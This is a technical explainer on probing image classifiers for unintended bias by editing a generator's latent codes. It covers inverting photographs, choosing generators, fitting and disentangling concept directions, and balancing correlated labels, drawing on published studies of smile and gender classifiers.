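# Testing which concepts an image classifier responds to by editing latent codes

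## What the probe does

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number, or one number for each class. A smile classifier, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as "smiling". Developers train it on thousands of photographs labelled with the right answer but not the reason for it. The score should depend on the shape of the mouth and not on makeup, hair colour or beards, but if those features were correlated with smiles in the training photographs, the classifier may have learned to depend on them too.

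A latent-edit probe tests whether a classifier responds to a particular concept, one concept at a time. To test makeup, for example, the tester uses an image generator, a model that turns a list of numbers into a picture, to make two versions of one face that differ in makeup, and then compares the classifier's scores for the two. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) developed the procedure in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, using a smile classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face.

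### One probe, step by step

The trained classifier f gives an image x the score f(x). The probe does not change f, and the tester needs access only to its scores, not its inner workings. A generator G produces an image G(z) from a list of numbers z, called the latent code. Denton and colleagues used latent codes with 128 entries and images of 128 by 128 pixels. Their generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images by competing with a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

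Finally, the probe needs a direction d, a vector with as many entries as z. No single one of the 128 numbers controls makeup, but a combination of small changes across all of them produces a more heavily made-up face. Denton and colleagues used labelled photographs to estimate that combination, and d is their estimate. Makeup is then the target concept, the human-named property that the edit should change.

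One probe takes four steps:

1. Decode z, which gives the unedited face G(z).
2. Decode z + d, which gives the edited face G(z + d).
3. Run the classifier on both images.
4. Subtract the unedited score from the edited one.

The response is the change in the classifier's score, f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)). Suppose the classifier scores the unedited face at 0.46 and the same face with makeup added at 0.57. The response is +0.11, and the score has crossed 0.5, so the predicted class changes from "not smiling" to "smiling". Because a single face proves little, testers average the response over many codes. Denton and colleagues did this and found that several edits changed the smile score even though the mouth looked the same.

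The generator, G, produces both images whose scores are subtracted. To start from a photograph, a tester must first find a code from which G reproduces it, a step known as inversion. The reproduction is never quite perfect, so the baseline is the score of the decoded image rather than that of the photograph. Otherwise the difference would combine the effect of the makeup with the effect of the inversion's errors.

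A response describes only the classifier. If a smile score rises when makeup is added to a face, that is not evidence that people who wear makeup smile more. The response alone also doesn't show whether it is a fault. An edit to the mouth should change a smile score, and Denton and colleagues refer to a potential bias only when people think the edited property should be irrelevant to the task.

### Why photographs with and without makeup do not settle it

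There is a cheaper test that needs no generator. Sort real photographs by whether the person wears heavy makeup, and compare the classifier's mistakes in the two piles. Denton and colleagues report these error rates for their smile classifier, along with those for other labels:

| Photographs labelled | Non-smiling faces classified as smiling | Smiling faces missed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup | 19.0% | 4.1% |
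| No heavy makeup | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Lipstick | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| No lipstick | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| No beard | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Beard | 10.7% | 11.7% |

On faces with makeup, the classifier wrongly finds more smiles and misses fewer real ones. The same pattern appears on faces with lipstick and on faces without a beard, but these are largely the same faces. The classifier might depend on makeup, the missing beard, hair length, or something CelebA has no label for, and any of these would produce much the same table.

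Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, describe a test set of parliamentarians' portraits from Scandinavia and Africa in which hair length and skin colour vary together. Very few of the men have long hair and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair, so comparing error rates by skin colour is partly comparing them by hair length. When they tested gender classifiers on the photographs, the results suggested biases by gender and skin colour, whereas tests on generated faces, varied one property at a time, suggested biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The second list could be wrong, since it depends on the quality of the edits, but the lists differ enough to change an engineer's next step, such as which photographs to add to the training set.

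Error rates on photographs are the right measure of who bears the mistakes in a given population, but they do not isolate a cause. To do that, the tester has to change one property and hold the rest fixed. One way is to retouch real photographs. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite an earlier study that did this for skin colour, but the researchers who ran it judged the approach too laborious for properties such as hair length. A generator makes the same kind of experiment easy.

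### Saliency maps, TCAV and counterfactual search

A saliency map shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the classifier's output. For a smile classifier, it might highlight the lips and cheeks. Lipstick, blush and the curve of the mouth all appear there, and the map does not show which of them matters. *Explaining in Style* (2021) notes that saliency maps are also poor at showing properties without a specific location, such as size or colour. People also find the maps hard to read. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, determined whether the picture or the caption mattered more to each network, and showed saliency maps to 50 people. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

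Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The analyst collects pictures that show a concept and a set of random pictures, runs both through the image classifier, and records the activations (intermediate numbers) at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the vector at right angles to its boundary represents the concept. The derivative of the class score along this vector shows whether a tiny step towards the concept would raise the score, and the TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which it would. Denton and colleagues borrowed this way of fitting a vector but applied it to the generator's latent codes. This lets the analyst see the edited face and check whether adding "makeup" also lengthened the hair, which isn't possible with a step inside the classifier because it produces no picture.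 TCAV needs no generator, and Denton and colleagues suggest using it to find a suspect concept and then using the probe to confirm it.

The probe makes a change chosen in advance and measures the classifier's response, which may be zero. Counterfactual search instead looks for the smallest change to an image that would flip the prediction, as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) defines it, and any change that does so qualifies. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a blond-hair classifier, for which some methods alter hair colour and apparent gender together. They add that searches that follow the classifier's gradient are slow and often end in adversarial noise, a faint pattern that flips the prediction and means nothing to a person. Even a flip without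 these problems shows only that some set of changes is enough. If the search never tried changing makeup, its result doesn't show whether the classifier responds to makeup.

The distinction between the last method and the probe has blurred. Bender and colleagues produce their counterfactuals by moving one component of an image's representation at a time, decoding the result and running the real classifier on it. In effect, this repeats the four steps above for each direction in a dictionary. On a simple synthetic benchmark, their system made about 48 images a second, while the strongest gradient-based search they tried made roughly one every 50 seconds. However, the slower search helped more in repairing a faulty classifier on that benchmark.

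### What has to hold for a valid reading

A tester who concludes from a 0.11 rise in the score that the classifier reacts to makeup is assuming that the edit changed nothing else the classifier uses. Moving along the makeup direction of Denton and colleagues sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. These properties occur together in CelebA, and the generator had learned them together, which is called entanglement. If the invented face above gained eyeshadow and lost a beard in the same edit, the loss of the beard might account for the whole 0.11. This is plausible for the smile classifier because it tends to give beardless photographs higher scores. Entanglement can also hide a real dependence on makeup. If makeup raises the score and a change of hairstyle lowers it by as much, the tester sees no response.

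The assumption need not hold exactly. The background can change without harm if the classifier ignores backgrounds, but the tester rarely knows what the classifier ignores, since the test is meant to find that out. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the idea that a generator can modify one attribute at a time as a strong assumption. They say it requires training data without correlations between attributes, which is almost never practical to obtain. They had people label the generated faces to account for unintended changes.

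A valid reading also requires that the classifier respond to decoded images as it does to photographs. Subtracting one score from another cancels a constant error, such as when the generator's slight blur lowers every smile score by 0.05. It does not help when the generator leaves out the features the classifier responds to. *Explaining in Style* describes such a case with retinal photographs and a classifier for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the back of the eye. When the generator was trained without the classifier, the classifier labelled every generated image "healthy", and changing the ten most promising attributes flipped none of the predictions. When the generator's training included the classifier's output, the same procedure flipped the prediction for every image. A tester using the first generator might have concluded from the lack of response that the classifier ignores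 the signs of disease, but it is more likely that the generator had never drawn them.

Faces seem to be an easier case. In the same experiments, including the classifier in the training made less than one percentage point of difference for perceived age and perceived gender. In *InvGAN*, Ghosh, Zietlow and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers for 20 CelebA attributes on the original photographs. The classifiers' mean average precision was 0.81 on the originals and at most 0.04 lower on reconstructions. An average can hide a large drop for a single attribute, and *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) found that the fine local detail lost in GAN inversion contains information that classifiers need.

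Better generators have not removed the difference between synthetic pictures and photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an experiment with 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears and synthetic counterparts made from written descriptions of them, in which a neural network told the two apart with very high confidence. A smile classifier need not use a difference that another network can detect. But the same paper includes a classifier trained on correct labels for the synthetic pictures and inverted labels for the real ones, and tests on synthetic pictures alone would not reveal that it fails on photographs. Although nobody would build a smile classifier that way, the example shows that support for this assumption has to come from real images.

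The direct check is to classify a photograph and its unedited reconstruction and compare the outputs. *PRISM* (2025) reports this comparison for medical images made with a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that forms a picture by removing noise step by step. The classifier's outputs barely changed, so a medical setting does not rule out the method. However, the check covers only the unedited reconstruction, because there is usually no photograph of the person in the edited makeup to compare with the edited face.

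## Choosing an image generator and encoding images

A probe can test only properties that its generator can depict and change. The three candidate families of generator are variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion autoencoders. They differ in how sharp their images are, how cleanly editing the latent code changes the image, and how easily a tester can find the code for a real photograph.

### Three families of generator

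A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a photograph into a short list of numbers, with a range of uncertainty around each, and the decoder rebuilds the photograph from values drawn at random within those ranges. Training penalises differences between the copy and the original, as well as codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. As a result, nearby codes usually decode to similar images. The encoder also lets a tester encode any photograph in a single pass. However, the decoded images tend to be blurry. If the code does not record where each strand of hair lies, the decoder keeps its average error low by producing a smooth patch, the average of all the possible strands. Skin texture and eyelashes would be mostly lost too, so a classifier that depends on them would have little to respond to.

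A GAN makes sharper images, because the competing network would easily recognise a smooth patch as fake. However, an ordinary GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a photograph is a separate problem. Much of the work on editing faces uses StyleGAN, a GAN that converts its code several times to make an image. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) describes the stages in the second version, StyleGAN2. An image begins as 512 random numbers, a point in the space Z. A small network turns them into 512 other numbers, a point in the space W. Each layer of the generator then converts that point into its own set of scaling factors, which strengthen or weaken the patterns the layer draws. The version that makes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 9,088 of these factors, which together form StyleSpace.

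A tester can add a direction at any of these stages, but the later ones tend to give cleaner edits. Le Coz and colleagues plotted the codes of generated handwritten digits in two dimensions and marked the digits that a classifier got wrong. In Z, the misclassified digits were scattered among the correctly classified ones. The two groups were separated in W, and more clearly in StyleSpace, although nobody had trained the generator to separate them.

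A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using a network that predicts the noise in an image. A diffusion autoencoder gives this network an extra input, a vector z that summarises what the image should show. In the standard design, the encoder that produces z is trained together with the decoder. Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (Bender and colleagues) instead takes z from a large pretrained image network and trains only the decoder.

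The latent code therefore has two parts, the summary z and the starting noise x_T. In Bender and colleagues' face model, z has 768 numbers and x_T has 49,152, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The tester edits z and keeps x_T fixed. The noise carries what z does not determine, such as pose, layout and texture, so keeping it fixed produces an edit of the same photograph rather than a new picture of someone else with makeup. Bender and colleagues observe this division in practice but give no guarantee that it holds. The noise can also hold more than layout. In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encoded a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, with an angler. Changing the noisy part of the code altered the angler but left the fish almost unchanged.

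Diffusion models make sharp images and, with the right inversion, can reproduce a photograph exactly, but each image takes many passes through the network, while a GAN needs only one. They now dominate work on visual counterfactuals, where Bender and colleagues describe a rapid shift away from GANs and VAEs. VAEs are still used as a component, since many diffusion models denoise a compressed image that a VAE decoder then turns into pixels.

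### From a photograph to its code

A tester can invert a GAN in two basic ways. One is to train an encoder E on many images so that G(E(x)) resembles x, and then encode each new photograph in one pass. The other is to search for a code separately for each photograph x. The tester starts from some code w, then repeatedly decodes it, measures the difference between G(w) and x, and uses the gradient to adjust w. Per-image optimisation usually matches the photograph more closely but takes much longer.

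Many projects combine an encoder with optimisation. *Anycost GANs for Interactive Image Synthesis and Editing* (2021) describes a system that starts from the encoder's output and improves it with 100 rounds of optimisation. The optimisation minimises a combination of the squared error between pixels and LPIPS, a distance that compares two images through the features of a pretrained network and is lower when they look more alike.

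Diffusion models need other methods, because the tester has to find a starting noise from which the denoising steps lead back to the photograph. Let x₀ be the photograph and xₜ a version with noise added up to step t, so that

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise,

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) is a way of running the model without adding fresh randomness, so each step follows from the one before and the tester can run the steps backwards. Write yₜ for xₜ divided by √aₜ, and rₜ for the ratio of noise to signal, √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ). One step of DDIM inversion is

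yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ) · ε(xₜ, t, z),

where ε is the network's prediction of the noise. Repeating this up to the last step gives x_T. To decode, the tester takes the same steps in the other direction, with the edited summary z′ in place of z.

Even without an edit, decoding does not exactly reproduce the original image. For the step between xₜ and the noisier xₜ₊₁, the network predicts the noise from xₜ when encoding and from xₜ₊₁ when decoding. These predictions differ slightly, and the differences accumulate over the steps. Bender and colleagues, who use 20 steps, report that the result looks smoothed and lacks fine detail, which they consider tolerable at low resolution.

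Edit-friendly DDPM inversion avoids this loss by storing a correction for every step. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) is the original form of diffusion sampling, in which each step computes an average μₜ and adds random noise of size σₜ. The inversion works as follows:

1. Make noisy versions of the photograph for every step, drawing the noise for each one independently.
2. For each step, use the original z to compute the average μₜ(xₜ, z) to which the model would move from xₜ.
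3. Store the noise map that bridges the gap to the next version, nₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μₜ(xₜ, z)) / σₜ.
4. To decode, start from x_T and compute xₜ₋₁ = μₜ(xₜ, z′) + σₜ · nₜ at each step, with the edited z′.

If z′ equals z, the averages in the last step cancel and the formula returns exactly the xₜ₋₁ from which the tester computed nₜ. Repeating this at each step reproduces the photograph. If z′ is edited, the averages change while the stored noise stays the same. The code is very large. With 20 noise maps, a face of 128 by 128 pixels takes about a million numbers. If the model works on compressed images, only the compressed image is recovered exactly, so any detail lost in the VAE's compression is still missing.

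The inversion method affects the result of a probe. Bender and colleagues compared two diffusion inversion methods, DDIM and edit-friendly DDPM, on a blond-hair classifier, using the same generator and edit directions. The edits flipped the classifier's decision in 44.5% of attempts with DDIM and 53.0% with edit-friendly DDPM. On a synthetic benchmark of coloured squares, DDIM had the higher flip rate, at 55.2% compared with 50.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a flip rate reported without its inversion method is incomplete.

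### Why the best reconstruction may edit worst

A code that reproduces a photograph closely can still give poor results when edited. *Anycost GANs for Interactive Image Synthesis and Editing* compares two codes for the same portrait after the same edits. The code with the lower LPIPS loss, meaning the better reconstruction, produced clear artefacts. The researchers suggest that it lay outside the region on which the generator had trained. The paper shows only one portrait and does not report how often this happens, but the researchers took the problem seriously enough not to publish reconstruction scores for their optimisation method.

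*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) explains this more fully and tests it on a larger scale. A StyleGAN that makes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 18 places where a W code enters. In training, all 18 receive the same 512 numbers, but many photographs have no accurate match among such codes. Inversion methods therefore let the 18 codes differ and take values that the generator's mapping network would never produce. With 9,216 free numbers instead of 512, a search can match almost any photograph, but it can do so with combinations that the generator never received in training. There is no reason to expect a direction that adds makeup to ordinary codes to work on those combinations. In one illustration, Tov and colleagues generated a car from an ordinary code, re-encoded the picture in the larger space, and obtained nearly the same car.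 The same edits worked on the original code but warped the car's shape when applied to the new one.

To measure the trade-off, they trained two encoders. The first was trained only to reproduce the photograph. The second was also penalized when its 18 codes differed from one another or from the codes StyleGAN itself produces. They then edited photographs using each encoder and asked 87 people which result looked more realistic.

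| Photographs | LPIPS error, reconstruction only | LPIPS error, with penalties | Preferred edits from the encoder with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 86.5% |

For faces and horses, people strongly preferred the edits from the encoder that reproduced images less accurately, but for cars the encoder with the better edits was no less accurate. Automatic scores could not have replaced these judgments for faces, because two standard measures of realism ranked the encoders' edits differently. The respondents judged only realism, so their preferences don't show whether an edit also changed other features, and a realistic edit of makeup may have removed a beard.

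Artefacts that appear only after the edit harm a probe more than detail lost in encoding. The tester can see lost detail by comparing the photograph with the unedited reconstruction, and can measure how much the loss changes the classifier's output. Artefacts from the edit become part of the measured response, and the tester cannot subtract them. It is therefore usually better to accept a somewhat worse reconstruction to get cleaner edits, provided that it keeps the details the classifier might depend on. Tov and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human judges. The tester encodes a photograph, applies the edit, decodes the edited code, encodes the resulting image, undoes the edit, and measures how far the final code is from the first. A large distance suggests that the encoder and the edit do not work well together.

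Storing the noise does not remove the trade-off from diffusion models. In the version that Bender and colleagues use for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the noisy image from which decoding starts can contain so much of the original that changing z has little effect on the output. The reconstruction is then excellent, but a tester could mistake a failed edit for evidence that the classifier does not respond to the edited concept. Starting from a noisy image that contains less of the original gives z more influence but preserves less of the photograph.

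### The reconstruction baseline

Suppose a classifier f gives 0.80 on a photograph x. After encoding and decoding without an edit, the score is 0.70, and after the edit it is 0.55. The total change splits into two parts:

f(G(z + d)) − f(x) = [f(G(z)) − f(x)] + [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

−0.25 = −0.10 − 0.15

Encoding and decoding lower the score by 0.10, and the edit lowers it by another 0.15. Comparing the edited image directly with the photograph would overstate the edit's effect by two thirds. Predicted classes can mislead in the same way. If the photograph, its reconstruction and the edited image score 0.53, 0.48 and 0.46, the edited image has a different class from the photograph, but the class changed during encoding and decoding. The edit lowered the score by only 0.02.

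The subtraction works as long as the unedited reconstruction still shows the same person in the respects that matter. Tov and colleagues imagine an encoder that reproduces every face perfectly, except that it gives all the men a realistic beard, so the images look fine. If the tester then adds a beard to a man who was clean-shaven in the photograph, the edit changes little because the reconstruction already has one. The response is close to zero even if the classifier reacts strongly to beards. The first bracket would reveal the problem, because the score would jump between the photograph and its reconstruction. A tester should therefore report that gap next to the response, preferably for each group of photographs and not only as an average, because rises and falls can cancel.

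With edit-friendly DDPM inversion, the first bracket is close to zero by construction. This removes an error from the measurement, but it also makes the comparison useless as a test of the generator, because the stored noise would reproduce even a photograph of something the model never learned to generate. The noise is random, so inverting the same photograph again gives a slightly different edited image. Repeating the probe with new noise therefore shows how much of a response is due to chance.

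### What a generator leaves out

A generator may reproduce most of a scene well but be unable to draw one kind of object. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau and colleagues (2019) looked for such gaps in GANs that draw scenes such as bedrooms. They ran a segmentation network, which labels every region of a picture with the object it shows, on real and generated images to find types of object that were common in the real images but missing from the generated ones. They then took photographs containing these missing objects and searched for the closest reproduction that the GAN's later layers could make. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the GANs tended to leave an object out entirely rather than draw it badly.

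This is a problem for a probe because the decoded picture looks normal. If a face generator cannot draw hearing aids, encoding and decoding a photograph of someone wearing one produces a convincing face without it, and no direction in the latent space will add one. As with the retinal photographs, a response near zero is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores the feature.

Diffusion models also draw some concepts too rarely. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) gave four text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) the captions of real photographs and compared the generated images with the originals. To compare many concepts at once, they used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites an image's representation as a few active entries from a dictionary of 32,000.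 They scored each entry from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that it is equally active in real and generated images. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents scored below 0.1, so the models drew them far too rarely. Palm trees and wooden background textures scored above 0.9.

These scores measure how often a model draws something when given a caption, not whether it can. A model is unlikely to include a bird feeder if the caption does not mention one. The four models are also old, and later ones may fail to draw different things. A tester therefore has to check the generator in use. The simplest check is to encode and decode photographs that show the target concept and see whether the concept is still there. With stored noise, the tester should instead try to add the concept to photographs that lack it.

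### Which images to train the generator on

One argument for training the generator on the classifier's own training images is that they must contain any shortcut the classifier learned. Le Coz and colleagues added blur and noise to half of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained StyleGAN2 and one classifier on this mixture, and a second classifier on clean digits only. Moving along directions in StyleSpace produced noisier, fainter and misshapen digits, and the accuracy of the classifier trained on clean digits fell faster. A generator trained only on clean digits would not have learned to produce noise, so the test could have missed this weakness.

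A generator can entangle concepts that often occur together in its training set. If nearly everyone who smiles in the training set also wears makeup, the generator's makeup direction will probably change the mouth as well. The training set may also be too small. Bender and colleagues trained a decoder from scratch on about 1,000 tissue patches from a cancer dataset, but it produced unusable images, so they instead fine-tuned a model that had already been trained on other tissue images.

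In general, a sensible compromise is to start with a generator trained on a wide range of similar images, then adapt it to the classifier's domain. The images should include the suspected shortcut both with and without the class it accompanies. StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style*, goes further and fits the generator to one classifier. For common subjects, a tester may not need to train a generator, since Bender and colleagues have published ready-made decoders for everyday photographs.

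### Sampled codes or encoded photographs

A tester can obtain starting images by drawing codes at random or by encoding photographs. Random sampling takes little compute and can supply unlimited codes. It also avoids inversion, so the starting image is G(z) itself rather than an imperfect copy of a photograph. If the generator takes the class as an input, as the digit generator of Le Coz and colleagues does, the tester also knows which class each image is meant to show.

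However, an average over sampled codes describes the generator's own population of images, which may leave out some kinds of image and contain too many of others. The sampling settings also change this population. Many testers use truncation, which pulls each code towards the average code and gives more typical, better-looking images with less variety. For a face classifier, truncation could remove many of the unusual faces on which the classifier is most likely to fail. Le Coz and colleagues discarded codes far from the centre of the correctly classified images, where image quality fell and samples were few, so their accuracy curves do not cover the most extreme digits.

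By encoding photographs, the tester can choose which population the test describes. A company that uses a smile classifier on its customers' pictures can encode a random sample of them, and the average response then describes its customers, as far as the inversion reproduces their pictures. Neither the classifier nor the generator should have been trained on these photographs, because both may perform unusually well on familiar images. Photographs that reconstruct badly may have something in common, such as hats, glasses or dark lighting. If the tester drops the ones with hats, the result applies only to people without hats, so the tester should report how many photographs were dropped and what they showed.

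Edits that work on sampled codes may also fail on encoded ones. Tov and colleagues note that published editing methods often show their results on generated images, with only a few real photographs. A tester who has developed a makeup direction on sampled faces should therefore test it again on encoded photographs. If the average response is +0.11 on sampled faces and +0.02 on encoded ones, the classifier may react differently to the two populations, or the edit may be weaker on encoded photographs. Looking at the edited images can often reveal whether the edit is weaker.

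## Building an edit for a named concept

Before fitting a direction, a tester has to decide what the edit should change and who will judge whether it did. These decisions affect which labels to collect, which other properties to hold fixed, and what an engineer can learn from the classifier's response.

### Choosing the concept

CelebA labels each face as male or not, so a tester could fit a direction to that label as easily as to makeup. In *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) explain why they did not do this when testing their smile classifier. The label treats gender as binary and readable from a face, and they did not want to endorse that view by reporting results for it. It is also unclear whether the annotators recorded gender or sex. The photographs come largely from Hollywood and show a narrow range of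 gender expression, so an edit along "Male" would change whatever features go with the label in those photographs. They recommend editing mostly objective facial features, such as facial hair.

The last reason matters even to a tester who doesn't share the ethical concern. If an edit along a "Male" direction lowers a smile score by 0.1, the tester can't tell whether the classifier responded to the beard, the missing lipstick or the shorter hair, and so doesn't know which photographs to add to the training set. An edit that adds only a beard is more useful because it tests the effect of the beard separately.

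Observable features and social categories overlap. Denton and colleagues edited along CelebA's "Young" label, but warned that the direction reflects how the annotators applied the word. They also used the "Male" label to keep it from influencing their other directions.

Balakrishnan and colleagues edited perceived gender directly, because they were testing gender classifiers. A generated face belongs to no real person and so has no true gender. They therefore defined gender as what a casual observer reports on seeing the picture. Five people rated each face on a five-step scale from male to female, and their ratings of most attributes usually differed by less than one step. The raters could not reliably report anything beyond that scale, so the measure still treats gender as a single dimension, which Denton and colleagues object to, but the claim is more modest because it concerns only how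 people describe a picture.

The choice of edits depends largely on the classifier's task. A gender classifier is supposed to predict perceived gender, so its test needs both faces that people see as male and faces they see as female. For a smile classifier, separate edits of beards, makeup and hair length cover much of what a "Male" edit would change, and their results are easier to act on.

Some labels are unsuitable for testing a particular classifier. When Denton and colleagues moved codes along CelebA's "High Cheekbones" direction, the mouth changed significantly. Smiling raises the cheeks, so the annotators had probably applied the label more often to smiling people. Because the edit changes the mouth, a smile classifier's response to it can't be used to measure bias.

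It helps to define the concept in writing before looking at any results. For heavy makeup, the definition might include lipstick and eyeshadow, require the mouth's shape, facial hair and hair length to stay fixed, and specify that human raters will judge whether the edited face wears more makeup. Without a definition, a researcher whose edit also removes a beard may be tempted to count that change as part of the concept.

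### Fitting a direction to labelled codes

The standard recipe has four steps:

1. Collect codes for images that show the concept and for images that do not.
2. Fit a linear classifier to the codes. It learns a weight for each entry, w, and an offset b, so that w · z + b is positive for codes with the concept and negative for the others.
3. Divide w by its length. The result is d, the unit vector at right angles to the boundary between the two groups.
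4. Edit a code by adding αd, where α sets the strength. A negative α removes the concept.

A step along d raises the linear score more than any other step of the same length, which makes d a natural choice. However, the recipe does not penalise d for changing other properties.

Denton and colleagues began with CelebA's labelled photographs, so they needed an encoder to infer the photographs' latent codes. They trained it on generated images, whose codes they already knew, to minimise the distance between z and E(G(z)). For each label, they then took the inferred codes of 800 photographs with the label and 800 without it. They fitted the linear classifier on 80% of these codes and tested it on the rest. This approach uses existing labels, but the code inferred from a labelled photograph may decode to a face that lacks the labelled feature.

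The alternative is to sample the codes first and label the images they produce. Shen, Yang and colleagues (*InterFaceGAN*, 2020) generated 500,000 faces, partly to get enough people with glasses, which are rare in the training photographs. They used a classifier trained on CelebA to score each face for smiling, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two groups with the widest gap it can. With a GAN of the type that Denton and colleagues used, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the extreme codes held back for testing, and over 75% of all the others.

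A linear classifier can be accurate and still give a direction that changes more than the named concept. In that GAN's training photographs, older men were more likely to wear glasses. A classifier could therefore separate the glasses codes fairly well by finding the codes of older men, and moving a code along its direction would make the face older as well as add glasses.

The spread of codes in the latent space helps in choosing α. If the entries of z follow a standard normal distribution, random codes have a standard deviation of 1 along any unit direction. Shen and colleagues calculate that, with 512 entries, fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from a boundary through the origin. A step of 1 or 2 is therefore an ordinary difference between two generated faces. When Shen and colleagues moved codes much further, the face no longer looked like the same person. StyleGAN's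 W space has no fixed distribution of this kind, so the tester should sample codes there, measure their spread along d, and express α as a multiple of that spread.

### Balancing correlated labels

The simplest way to keep age out of a glasses direction is to fit the direction on codes where age and glasses are unrelated. Denton and colleagues did this for two labels, smiling and "Male". They made smiling equally common in the groups with and without each attribute so that no direction would encode the smile itself. The mouth then stayed nearly still along many directions, but beards and hair length still changed along the makeup direction.

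In *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) balanced four labels together: glasses, gender, smiling and age. Four yes-or-no labels have 16 combinations, such as a young, smiling woman without glasses. They generated up to a million faces, labelled them with a classifier, discarded those where the classifier's confidence was below 0.9, and drew 1,000 latent codes spread evenly over the combinations, or about 62 for each.

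They also replaced the support vector machine with a simpler rule. The direction is the average code of faces with the attribute minus the average code of faces without it:

d ∝ mean(z with the concept) − mean(z without the concept)

If older men are over-represented among the faces with glasses, this difference also includes what distinguishes older men from everyone else. That part roughly cancels once each combination of age and sex is equally common among faces with and without glasses. On balanced codes, the rule gave less entangled directions than the support vector machine did.

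Each further label doubles the number of combinations, so 20 labels would produce more than a million. Some combinations are also rare in the generator's output. When the researchers increased the sample to 10,000 codes, several combinations ran out of codes and the directions became more entangled. Reusing the rare codes reduced the problem. A tester can balance the few properties that seem most likely to affect the classifier, but not every property labeled in CelebA.

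The properties correlated with a concept depend on the generator's training data as well as the concept. Shen and colleagues found almost no correlation between smiling and gender in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, but found one in FFHQ, a collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr. A list of labels to balance that was made for one generator may therefore miss a correlation in another.

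### Labels from another classifier

Labelling half a million images by hand is impractical, so most projects use a classifier. *GANalyzer* (2023) used four ready-made classifiers to label 100,000 generated faces, and it describes heavy reliance on their performance as the approach's main drawback.

Random labelling errors mostly make a direction noisier, but systematic errors change which attributes it edits. Suppose the labelling classifier has learned from CelebA that people with beards do not wear makeup. It will then label bearded faces with eyeshadow as "no makeup", and the fitted makeup direction will also remove beards. Balancing the sample cannot correct this, because the makeup labels are wrong. Keeping only confident labels may make it worse, since a classifier is likely to be most confident about faces that show all the usual signs together.

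The same errors can also hide the problem if the tester checks the edited faces with the classifier that labelled the originals. A face that lost its beard will then receive a higher makeup score, and the edit will appear to have worked. Doubinsky and colleagues acknowledge that bias in their labelling classifier could affect both their directions and their evaluation. A labeller trained on the same photographs as the classifier under test would be the most circular choice, because the two may have learned the same shortcuts.

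For this reason, Balakrishnan and colleagues paid people to label faces instead of using a classifier. They fitted their directions to 5,000 generated faces. Five raters answered each of eight questions about every face, giving 200,000 answers. At 1.2 US cents an answer, this cost about $2,400. A tester interested only in makeup, beards and hair length would need 75,000 answers, or about $900. Raters bring their own assumptions about who wears makeup, but the tester can at least see where their answers disagree.

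### Removing an unwanted property from a direction

If a makeup direction still removes beards, the tester can fit a second direction to beards and subtract the part of the makeup direction that lies along it. This is called orthogonalisation because the result is orthogonal (at right angles) to the beard direction.

Take a latent space with only two numbers. Let n₁ = (1, 0) be the unit direction for makeup and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8) the unit direction for the absence of a beard. The overlap is their dot product:

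n₁ · n₂ = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

Each unit step along n₁ therefore raises the makeup score by 1 and the no-beard score by 0.6. To remove the overlap, subtract 0.6 times n₂ from n₁:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This vector has length 0.8, so dividing it by 0.8 gives the unit direction d = (0.8, −0.6). A unit step along d raises the makeup score by 0.8 and changes the no-beard score by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Lowering the second number offsets the pull towards a beardless face that comes from raising the first.

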